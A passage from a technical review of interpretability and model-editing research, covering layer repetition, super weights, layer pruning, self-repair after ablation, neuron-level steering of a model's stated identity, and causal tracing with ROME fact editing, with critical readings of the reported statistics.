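In a follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), he searched Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, using 16 arithmetic questions and 16 EQ-Bench scenarios. The best single block, layers 24 to 34, raised the maths score by 0.120 and the EQ score by 0.090, on scales from 0 to 1. He also tested 3,024 combinations of several blocks and 448 ways of repeating one layer up to eight times. He then measured 397 of the most promising versions again on 120 maths questions and 139 scenarios. Four of them offered the best trade-off between score and size:

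| Layers repeated | Extra computation | Maths | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31 to 33 | 4.7% | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30 to 34 | 7.8% | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26 to 33 | 12.5% | +0.028 | +0.101 |

The EQ gain held up, but the maths gain was less than a quarter of the best one in the search. Anyone who uses 16 questions to pick the best of thousands of versions should expect a drop like this, because the winner's score is partly luck. The larger maths test also had a different mix of questions. The original model had scored about 0.88 on the small test, so a gain of 0.12 brought the score almost to perfect, which left little room to distinguish between the best blocks.

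Repeating layer 33 alone gave most of the EQ gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a circuit must run as a whole. The small test had missed this because no repeat in its single-layer search, which included layer 33, raised the EQ score by more than 0.013. *One Layer, +12%*, a hobbyist's replication on a small model, also found that repeating a single layer worked best among 667 configurations.

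Ng could predict the results of his small tests fairly well. He trained a statistical model on thousands of measured versions, and its ranking of versions outside the training data correlated at 0.93 with their combined scores. But this kind of prediction first requires thousands of tests of the same model, and none of the versions he used it to pick from two million candidates made the final table.

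### Predicting the block without trying them all

*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) presents a faster way to find which block of layers to repeat. The useful blocks are usually three to five layers wide, and a 40-layer model has about 110 blocks of those sizes. Testing them all takes 15 to 30 hours on a GPU. CircuitProbe ranks them in about five minutes on a CPU, without running a benchmark.

It passes 10 to 50 short texts through the model and records, among other statistics, how much each layer changes the residual stream:

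change at layer i = ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖

CircuitProbe then gives each candidate block two scores. The stability score is high where neighbouring layers make changes of similar size, especially just after a stretch of uneven changes. For example, if the first eight layers changed the stream by 50, 4, 20, 6, 5, 5, 6 and 5, this score would favour a block starting around layer 4. The anomaly score is high where the changes are unusually large and vary a lot between texts, which is typical of the last few layers. CircuitProbe rescales both scores to a 0–1 range and ranks each block by the higher one.

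Panuganti checked the predictions on three models. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, the best block found by an earlier search, layers 6 to 10, ranked sixth of 114 by stability score. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predicted block was the best of ten tested. In Mistral-7B, it was the best of 12, and running it twice raised a reasoning score from 29.4% to 70.6%.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and therefore about 75 candidates, so the best of ten may not be the best overall. The reasoning scores are all multiples of one-seventeenth, which suggests that the test had only 17 questions and that Mistral went from 5 correct answers to 12. The predictions are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the list of predicted blocks includes one starting at layer 6, but the block Panuganti tested as the top prediction starts at layer 3.

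Panuganti also reports that shifting a block by a single layer can remove the gain or make the model worse. But the searches of Qwen and Mistral moved the block five layers at a time, so they could not show the effect of a one-layer shift. The closest evidence comes from Mistral, where repeating two more layers turned the large gain into a small loss. Ng, by contrast, found a broad region of Qwen3.5-27B where repetition helped with maths.

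On a wider test of 250 questions, repeating a block raised the scores of four models with up to 3 billion weights by 0.4 to 10 points. It lowered the scores of both models with 7 billion weights, including Mistral, which had done best on the small test and fell from 52.8% to 47.2%. A score on 250 questions has a standard error of about three points, so only the largest gain, in TinyLlama, is clearly more than noise. Panuganti concludes that the technique suits small models, but that doesn't fit Ng's results with models of 27 and 72 billion weights.

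### Smaller steps

Ng and Panuganti mostly ran a block twice, and more passes can make a model much worse. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of Gemma 2-2B three times, trying every start and end layer. Every version did worse than the original on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated four middle layers of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. Two passes raised its average score on 16 tests by about half a point, but six passes lowered it by almost 18 points.

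Chen and colleagues explain this by what the later layers expect. Suppose that the stream is a single number x and the block adds 0.4 × (10 − x) to it. Starting from 0:

one pass: 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

a second pass: 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4

The later layers learned to work with values around 4, so 6.4 may confuse them. Chen and colleagues therefore run the block twice but add only half of its update each time:

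first half-step: 0 + ½ × 4 = 2

second half-step: 2 + ½ × 3.2 = 3.6

Averaging this with the ordinary result, 4, gives 3.8. The block has done extra computation, and the later layers still receive a value close to the usual one.

Lys and colleagues address this by averaging the state after each extra pass with the ordinary state. They used WinoGrande to choose one block per model and kept that block for five other benchmarks. With simple averaging, scores rose in 10 of 12 comparisons for two Gemma models. The largest gain was on school maths problems, from 25.0% to 26.0%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. In Llama-3-8B, only two of five scores rose. Adding random noise of the same size did not help, which suggests that the second pass does something useful in Gemma, but the effect is very small.

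Chen and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and benchmark. Scores rose by more than 0.3 points in 27 of them, changed by less than that in 12 and fell in six. The largest gain was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam in many subjects. The same model gained 2.01 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but that is only nine more correct answers out of 448.

They say they did not tune the method for each combination, but their appendix lists the "best loop configuration found" for each one, and the repeated layers differ between benchmarks even within one model. The count of 27 is therefore probably too favourable. In a more convincing test, on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, they chose which layers to repeat before scoring anything. All eight accuracy scores rose, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

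In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) used the half-step method on Qwen3-8B. The model's score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on school maths problems and from 76.0% to 76.6% on competition maths, but neither gain was statistically significant. The loop increased the computation per token by 25%. An ordinary Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long as the looped model and scored 80.2% on competition maths, so a developer with enough memory would do better to use the larger model.

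*Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) uses a language model to search for looping rules, which it writes as code, tests and revises. In one of the larger tests, with 4,145 questions, the resulting program raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 63.81% to 65.48%, a gain of only 1.67 percentage points.

### No agreement on where to loop

A developer could skip the search if useful blocks were always in the same place. Several studies propose a rule for where to find them, but the rules conflict. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, duplicated only the attention part of each layer and found that this worked best in the first layers. Sukthanker and Cameron searched two Qwen3.5 models for the block that, when run twice, most improved the models' predictions of reasoning text.

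| Study | Models | Best place to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Neuroanatomy II* | Qwen3.5-27B | About halfway through |
| Chen and colleagues | Nine architectures | 45 to 60% of the way through |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3 | 40 to 60% of the way through |
| Panuganti | Nine models | First 10 to 25%, or last 15% |
| Eyal and colleagues | Several, attention only | The first layers |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | The first quarter |

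The findings disagree even within a single model family. In the two smaller Qwen3.5 models, repeating a block that started between layers 13 and 20 of 32 made predictions worse than repeating nothing, whereas Ng found that the middle was the best place to repeat a block in Qwen3.5-27B. The studies judged blocks by different tests, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Ng offers a reason to repeat the middle layers rather than others. He gave Qwen3.5-27B a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. In the middle layers, the activations for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for two different sentences in the same language. If these layers all represent meaning in a similar format, each should be able to process another's output. This argument is plausible, but it is based on four sentences and does not explain why repeating the first layers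 worked best in other models.

### What training adds

A network can also learn from the start to reuse its layers. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) trained models of several designs on the same data. One had 12 distinct layers and ran the middle four of them four times, so each token went through 24 layers, counting repeats. Another, a "depth-grown" model, started shallow and got deeper during training by copying its middle layers. Each copy then learned separately. The table gives the scores for the larger of the two model sizes tested. The reasoning puzzles include tracking variables, such as finding c when a = 3, b = 8 and c = a.

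| Design | Distinct layers | Layers run | Factual questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 | 12 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| Looped middle | 12 | 24 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
| Standard | 24 | 24 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Depth-grown | 24 | 24 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 48.0 |

Looping improved performance on the puzzles but not factual recall. This makes sense if facts are stored in the weights, since looping adds computation but no weights. The looped model beat the standard 24-layer model on the puzzles but did only half as well on maths word problems, so "reasoning" did not improve as a single trait.

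Kapl and colleagues then repeated a middle block in the finished depth-grown models, which had never been trained with a loop. Accuracy on some puzzles as much as doubled, a far larger effect than in ordinary models. The neighbouring blocks had begun as copies of each other, which may be why they could process each other's output.

Adding a loop to a finished model and training it briefly is less successful. Sukthanker and Cameron compared each looped Qwen3.5 model with a copy that had the same short round of training but no loop. With 0.8 billion weights, the looped model scored 48.3% on two maths tests, compared with 44.2% for the copy. The loop made no significant difference at 4 or 9 billion weights, even on harder tests that left plenty of room for improvement.

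Even in the small model, part of the gain came from finishing more answers, as it did for the edited Qwen3.5-0.8B. A simple rule that stops the reasoning shortly before the token limit and makes the model answer raised the twin's score to about 54%, well above the looped model without the rule. When both models had the rule and the twin used the same amount of computation in the way that helped it most, the looped model still led by 57.3% to 54.8%. The loop therefore improved the small model somewhat, but a comparison with the original alone would have overstated its benefit, because the stopping rule can provide part of the gain without the loop.

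Longer training seems to help. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) converted a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights into a looped one. Sukthanker and Cameron report that this took 60 to 84 billion tokens of training, while their own experiments used at most 5.2 billion. The converted model beat a copy given the same extra training without a loop, but trailed a larger model.

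Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T2MLR*, use the middle layers differently. Normally, the early layers cannot see what the deeper layers worked out for the previous token. Cai and colleagues store the previous token's state r after a later layer and add it to the current token's state h before an earlier one. Leaving out a term that rescales h, the calculation is:

h′ = h + gate × W r

Training sets the matrix W and the gate, which controls how much of the stored state enters. Each token still passes through every layer only once, so the connection adds at most about 8% overhead when generating text, although it adds considerably more during training. Connecting only the middle fifth of the layers often worked better than connecting all of them. The researchers also added the connection to a finished model with 1.7 billion weights and trained it briefly on maths. This model scored 39.9%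 on school maths problems and 18.0% on competition maths, compared with 35.8% and 12.8% for a copy with the same training but no connection.

### Skill and character

Repeating layers without training has mostly produced small gains on multiple-choice exams and, in Ng's case, on judging emotions. The losses can be much larger than the gains. Repeating a late block in Qwen2.5-7B left its reasoning score at 100% but cut its maths score by 33%. Panuganti suspects that repetition can also disrupt instruction-following and formatting, which would explain why Mistral improved on the small test but got worse on the wider one.

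There is hardly any evidence about character. EQ-Bench comes closest, but it tests skill at reading emotions, which someone can have without being kind. Chen and colleagues' 30-billion-weight model improved by only 0.49 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and so depends on knowledge as well as honesty. Neither they nor Ng, Panuganti, or Lys and colleagues report testing generosity, flattery or the refusal of harmful requests. A repeated block processes every input, including harmful requests and pleas for sympathy, so there is no reason to assume that it changes only skills.

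## Removing or pushing single components

Many models tolerate having a few layers run twice or removed. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that a 32-layer LLaMA-2 model had a perplexity of 7.9 with four layers skipped and 14.6 with eight. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. But the size of the removed part is a poor guide to the damage. Zeroing a single weight in OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.3 billion weights, raised its perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884.

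### Super weights

Researchers call weights like this one super weights. Without it, OLMo-1B continued "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean" and then kept repeating itself.

The weight is in the last matrix W of an early MLP, the same kind of matrix that Astra edited in Qwen. With h for the activations that the matrix receives, number i of its output is:

outputᵢ = Wᵢ₁h₁ + Wᵢ₂h₂ + Wᵢ₃h₃ + …

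If one weight and the activation it multiplies are both very large, their product dominates the sum. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the resulting "massive activations" arise in a single layer, for only a few tokens, and then persist in the residual stream through the later layers. In the next layer, attention heads start to put much of their attention on one token, usually the first, regardless of its content. Zeroing a super weight therefore removes a signal that many later layers rely on.

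In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed super weights that earlier work had identified in five models, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights instead and found no measurable effect. They conclude that not all models have this weakness. But they chose the weights differently in the second group, so those models may have super weights that are not among their largest.

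The measured damage also depends on the test. A model that can no longer write may still rank four given answers fairly well. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

An attempt to repair OLMo-1B worked surprisingly well. The researcher kept the damaged model's weights fixed and trained a single vector, added to the matrix row that had contained the deleted weight, to make the model imitate the original. After 400 training steps on a laptop, perplexity had fallen to 25.2. The correction spread the change over many entries of the row rather than simply restoring the deleted weight, and keeping only the 16 largest entries made the model significantly worse. In LLaMA 2 7B, by contrast, fine-tuning restored the super weight to within 0.0001 of its original value, according to *Rethinking the Role of Tensor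 Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026).

The weights most important to a model can be poor ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on science questions. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

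### Which layers a model can lose

Multiple-choice tests also make removing layers look safer than it is. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Some layers were almost redundant, such as early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama. Removing others sharply reduced scores on maths word problems and programming, while news summaries mostly stayed about as good. The position of the critical layers varied between models.

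The models had lost specific skills as well as the ability to write long answers. After some removals in the middle of the network, they could no longer reliably produce the first token of the answer to a sum like (7 + 5) − 6. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to close its brackets when writing code.

These skills were hard to restore. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of each model's layers, then trained it on maths answers written by the intact version. Llama's score on school maths problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the removal. Mistral's score reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before. With more general training, Llama regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required it to write an answer.

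### Self-repair

Removing a component may do little harm because the network has redundant layers. Self-repair can also limit the harm, as later parts of the network change their output after the removal and partly compensate for it. Self-repair doesn't change the weights, unlike when the 27-billion-weight Qwen model edited a damaged copy of itself.

Researchers first noticed in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that other components can take over when some are removed. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than the score for "John". Removing all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads that contribute little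 in the intact model take over. Removing the three heads and their eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a larger model, a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. When they removed an attention layer while the model completed factual sentences, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the correct answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together offset about 70% of the loss.

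Self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend too much on any of them. Dropout was a suspected cause, but this model showed self-repair even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout.

A simple example shows how self-repair can mislead. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer, and neurons in a later layer respond by subtracting 70% of whatever the head adds:

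intact model: 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6

head removed: 0 − 0 = 0

Removing the head lowers the answer's score by only 0.6, although the head was contributing 2.0. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the answer's score minus the change in the head's own contribution, which gives −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. A researcher who looked only at the drop in score would rank this head below one that contributes 1.0 with nothing opposing it. The 0.6 figure correctly predicts the effect of removing the head alone, but it may be badly wrong if someone also removes the later neurons.

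Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but its size varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the loss, so removing a useful head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, a fixed correction, such as assuming that 70% of every loss comes back, would not make ablation results reliable.

### What causes the compensation

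Some of it is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing its final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. Suppose that the right answer has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes this rescaling 2% stronger:

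change in score = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

More than half the expected loss disappears without any other component reacting. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's contribution on average across many layers.

They also traced part of the effect to small groups of neurons like those in the example above, which partly cancel a head's output until that output is removed. These neurons differed between prompts. The most frequent one in their main example was among the top ten in only 16% of the cases examined.

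Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition is the general explanation, and that nothing switches on in response to damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that distinguished true statements from false ones. Rather than just removing this signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied it gradually. Its strength λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they indicate the opposite. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

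contribution = own + γλ

A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.8 contributes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 in the normal model, so it works against the right answer. With the signal removed, it contributes 0.5. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but an ordinary ablation compares only these two points, so the component appears to have started compensating for the missing signal. A component with own = 0.8 and γ = −0.8 would contribute nothing in the normal model and 0.8 after the ablation, so it would look like a backup that was inactive until then.

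Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The lines also predicted contributions at strengths not used for fitting, typically to within 9% of the component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch. It also makes self-repair less puzzling, because a model need not have learned to handle damage that never happens in normal use.

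It is less clear how general the rule is, because all four models did the same true-or-false task and Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output was related to words such as "true" and "lie". They did find the same pattern in seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test. In the four larger models, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

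Developers would most like to predict compensation before removing anything. Ahmad and colleagues partly predicted it from the weights by measuring how closely the direction the signal neurons write to matches the direction a later component reads from. The match had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the strength of that component's response, but it did not predict whether the component would help or oppose.

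Gong and colleagues found backups more directly, by measuring each head's importance before and after removing the main heads and looking for the largest increases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method identified GPT-2's eight known backups with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups are specific to the main heads. Because the method requires removing the main heads first, a developer can't use it to predict what removing them will do.

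### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Self-repair happens while the network computes a single token. Some models can also recover over the course of an answer, as Llama-3.3-70B did when it abandoned an answer that steering had taken off topic and started again. To find the internal source of this behaviour, McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's activations on its own answers with those on answers shuffled between questions. They found 26 sparse autoencoder features that distinguished the two.

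Setting these 26 features to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% of steered answers to 2.8%, while zeroing random features caused no such reduction. The features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still occur without them. About half of the features were more active on the matching answers, so they are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, where the answer had clearly gone wrong but the model could still write coherently. It was about as common when the researchers steered with vectors made from Wikipedia text, so it does not depend on autoencoder features. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it more likely to write that it had made a mistake and restart, but its restarts were no more successful.

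The counts include only answers in which the model openly started again, not any in which it drifted back to the subject without comment. Resistance to steering may therefore be more common than the counts indicate.

### Removing the units behind an ability

If an ability depended on its own set of neurons, a developer could remove that ability and leave the others intact. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this is partly possible. It tests six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (maths, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

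Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each MLP neuron, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if the neuron took its activation from the other question. They then made that replacement in the top 0.1% of neurons for one task while the model did a different task, and measured the loss of accuracy.

| Area the neurons came from | Loss on other tasks in the same area | Loss on tasks in other areas |
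|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The damage was fairly specific, especially for language. Models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly, and models without their physical-reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in grammatical English. Replacing the activations with averages or zeros gave similar results.

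But these areas are not cleanly separable modules. The top neurons for two tasks in the same area overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas. Removing the neurons for one social task barely affected the others, so someone who wanted to remove social reasoning altogether would have to find many sets of neurons. Nobody had trained these models to keep their abilities in separate modules, as researchers do with some other models.

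Earlier claims to have found a "language network" were weaker. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticises these experiments for setting neurons to zero, which can do general damage if some of the neurons normally have extreme values. Super weights show how severe this damage can be. A drop in language scores is therefore weak evidence that the neurons specialise in language.

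The effect of removing neurons can depend on how they are selected, even when the target is as concrete as a language. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models. Removing neurons that seemed selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing neurons that seemed selective for English made no clear difference between the two languages in 12 of the 17. Ranking the neurons another way reversed the asymmetry. Languages also share many of the same components. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), removing a common core disrupted every language, while removing the parts specific to one language had smaller and more selective effects.

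Results for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, are even less specific. A typical test describes a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. Sam reads the label without looking inside, and the model has to predict what Sam thinks is in the bag. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), Wu, Guo and colleagues searched for the weights that most affect such answers, and excluded those that also matter for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced at most 0.005% of each model's weights with the average of the other weights in the same matrix.

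| Model | Theory-of-mind score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3 | 38.1 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8 | 63.4 |

Changing random weights had no such effect. But the affected models also became worse at copying text they had just read, and most scored lower on MMLU. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the mechanism attention uses to track the positions of tokens. Jamba, which does not use that mechanism, was unharmed. These weights seem to help a model keep track of where things are in a text. Stories about mistaken beliefs require this, but so do many other tasks. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a similar result: removing subnetworks for theory of mind also impaired models' ability to follow objects through a story and to understand implied meanings.

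The reported effect is also probably too large, because Wu and colleagues tried up to 25 amounts of damage for each model and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most. Even at that amount, an average could hide changes in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's overall score hardly moved, yet its score on one kind of false-belief question rose from 18.5 to 54.5.

### Pushing every neuron in a model

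A researcher can also push a single component instead of removing it. Joshua Fonseca Rivera's *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) does this for all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B. For each neuron in turn, he added a large multiple of w, the neuron's column in the MLP's last matrix, to the residual stream, or subtracted it, and asked the model "Who are you?":

h′ = h ± α r (w / ‖w‖)

Here r is the typical length of the stream vector at that layer, and α started at 1.25. The initial push was therefore longer than the vector it changed, and stronger than any used to produce Ong and colleagues' matrix. If the reply was incoherent, he reduced α in steps to as little as 0.5.

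Normally, the model answers that it is Qwen, a language model made by Alibaba. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, with one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

The push is ordinary steering along one neuron's direction, at a strength the neuron may never reach on its own, so it doesn't show that the model has a smallpox neuron. Many of these pushes may just move the model away from its usual assistant character, as steering did in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Pushes of equal length in random directions would be a useful comparison. If they produced about as many strange identities, the choice of neuron would matter much less than the size of the push.

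The replies are also not fully reproducible. Under strong pushes, about a third changed when only the batch, the group of prompts processed together, was different. Batching slightly alters rounding, which is usually harmless, but a strong push can leave two tokens so nearly tied that rounding determines which one the model picks. The clearest identities were more stable. Of the 580 that Fonseca Rivera retested in three batch arrangements, 536 reappeared. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the replies into categories, and no human has checked its labels.

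The experiment used only one question, so it is unknown whether a model that calls itself a virus would behave differently in a longer conversation. Breen, in *Talkie Persona Library*, repeated the method on a sample of neurons in Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, and obtained characters such as an Egyptian "sin-cleanser". He treats a surprising reply as a lead rather than as evidence of a stable identity. Talkie normally answers as a person of its time, so even a reply that claims a human identity may not result from the push.

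## Rewriting a fact where it appears to be stored

A more demanding test than removing a component is to find where a network stores something and replace it. Researchers have tried this longest with single facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. A fact is an easier target than a trait because it is easy to check whether the new answer appears, whether it still appears when the question is reworded, and whether other answers stay the same.

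### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the program stores all the activations. In the second, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model will probably get the city wrong. The third run repeats the second but restores the original activations at one token and one layer:

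effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

A large effect means that the restored state carries much of the information the model needs.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject ("Needle") brought back 8.7 points. At that token, MLPs had an effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the relevant part to the end of the sentence.

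### ROME, an edit to one matrix

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the last matrix W of an MLP as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of activations W receives at the subject's last token, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

Suppose that a researcher wants to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. ROME first averages the key for "Eiffel Tower" over 50 short random openings, which gives k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a". Finally, it changes the matrix to:

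W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other stored values as small as possible. Like Astra's edit to Qwen, this edit always adds a multiple of one vector, with a strength that depends on the input. For any other key k, the change is:

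W′k − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

If we ignore C, another landmark whose key has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with k\* receives 60% of the Eiffel Tower's change, assuming both keys have length 1. C turns the edit away from directions that many keys share, but some overlap remains, much as it does with steering directions under superposition.

In early tests by Meng and colleagues, ROME did well on CounterFact, a collection of false facts such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases and on 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer instead of using ROME reduced that figure to 40.4%. Another edit changed the Eiffel Tower's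 location to Rome. When asked about travelling there from Berlin, the model answered as if the tower were in Rome.

Edits also worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, as tracing had suggested. This seemed to confirm that the researchers had found where the model stores facts.

### Tracing a fact did not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could correctly reproduce. Tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for the facts that tracing locates there.

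A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The study used short English prompts and fairly small models, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge.

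### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Researchers use tracing to find where information normally comes from, and editing to test where they can override it. If layers 16 to 18 together add 3 to the score for "Paris", an edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 8 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer, even if layer 6 never held the Eiffel Tower's location. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact.

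Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a less obvious way for this to happen. Take an MLP with two activations. The first differs between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but the next matrix ignores it. The second could change the answer but is normally 0 for both:

Eiffel Tower: (2, 0)

Colosseum: (−2, 0)

A researcher now copies the value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. This adds (2, 2), so the activations become (0, 2). Neither prompt normally produces a 2 in the second position, and it can push the answer to "Paris". The intervention has opened a pathway the model does not normally use, but the researcher would wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction stores the location. Makelov and colleagues show that such a copying operation has an approximately equivalent rank-one edit,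 so ROME can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

### A better way to locate facts

Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that location does matter, but that causal tracing finds the wrong location. They say tracing favours the parts of a network that turn a recalled fact into an answer over the parts that look the fact up. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and took the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly to be the lookup layers. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to change the sport the models gave for 16 or 64 athletes.

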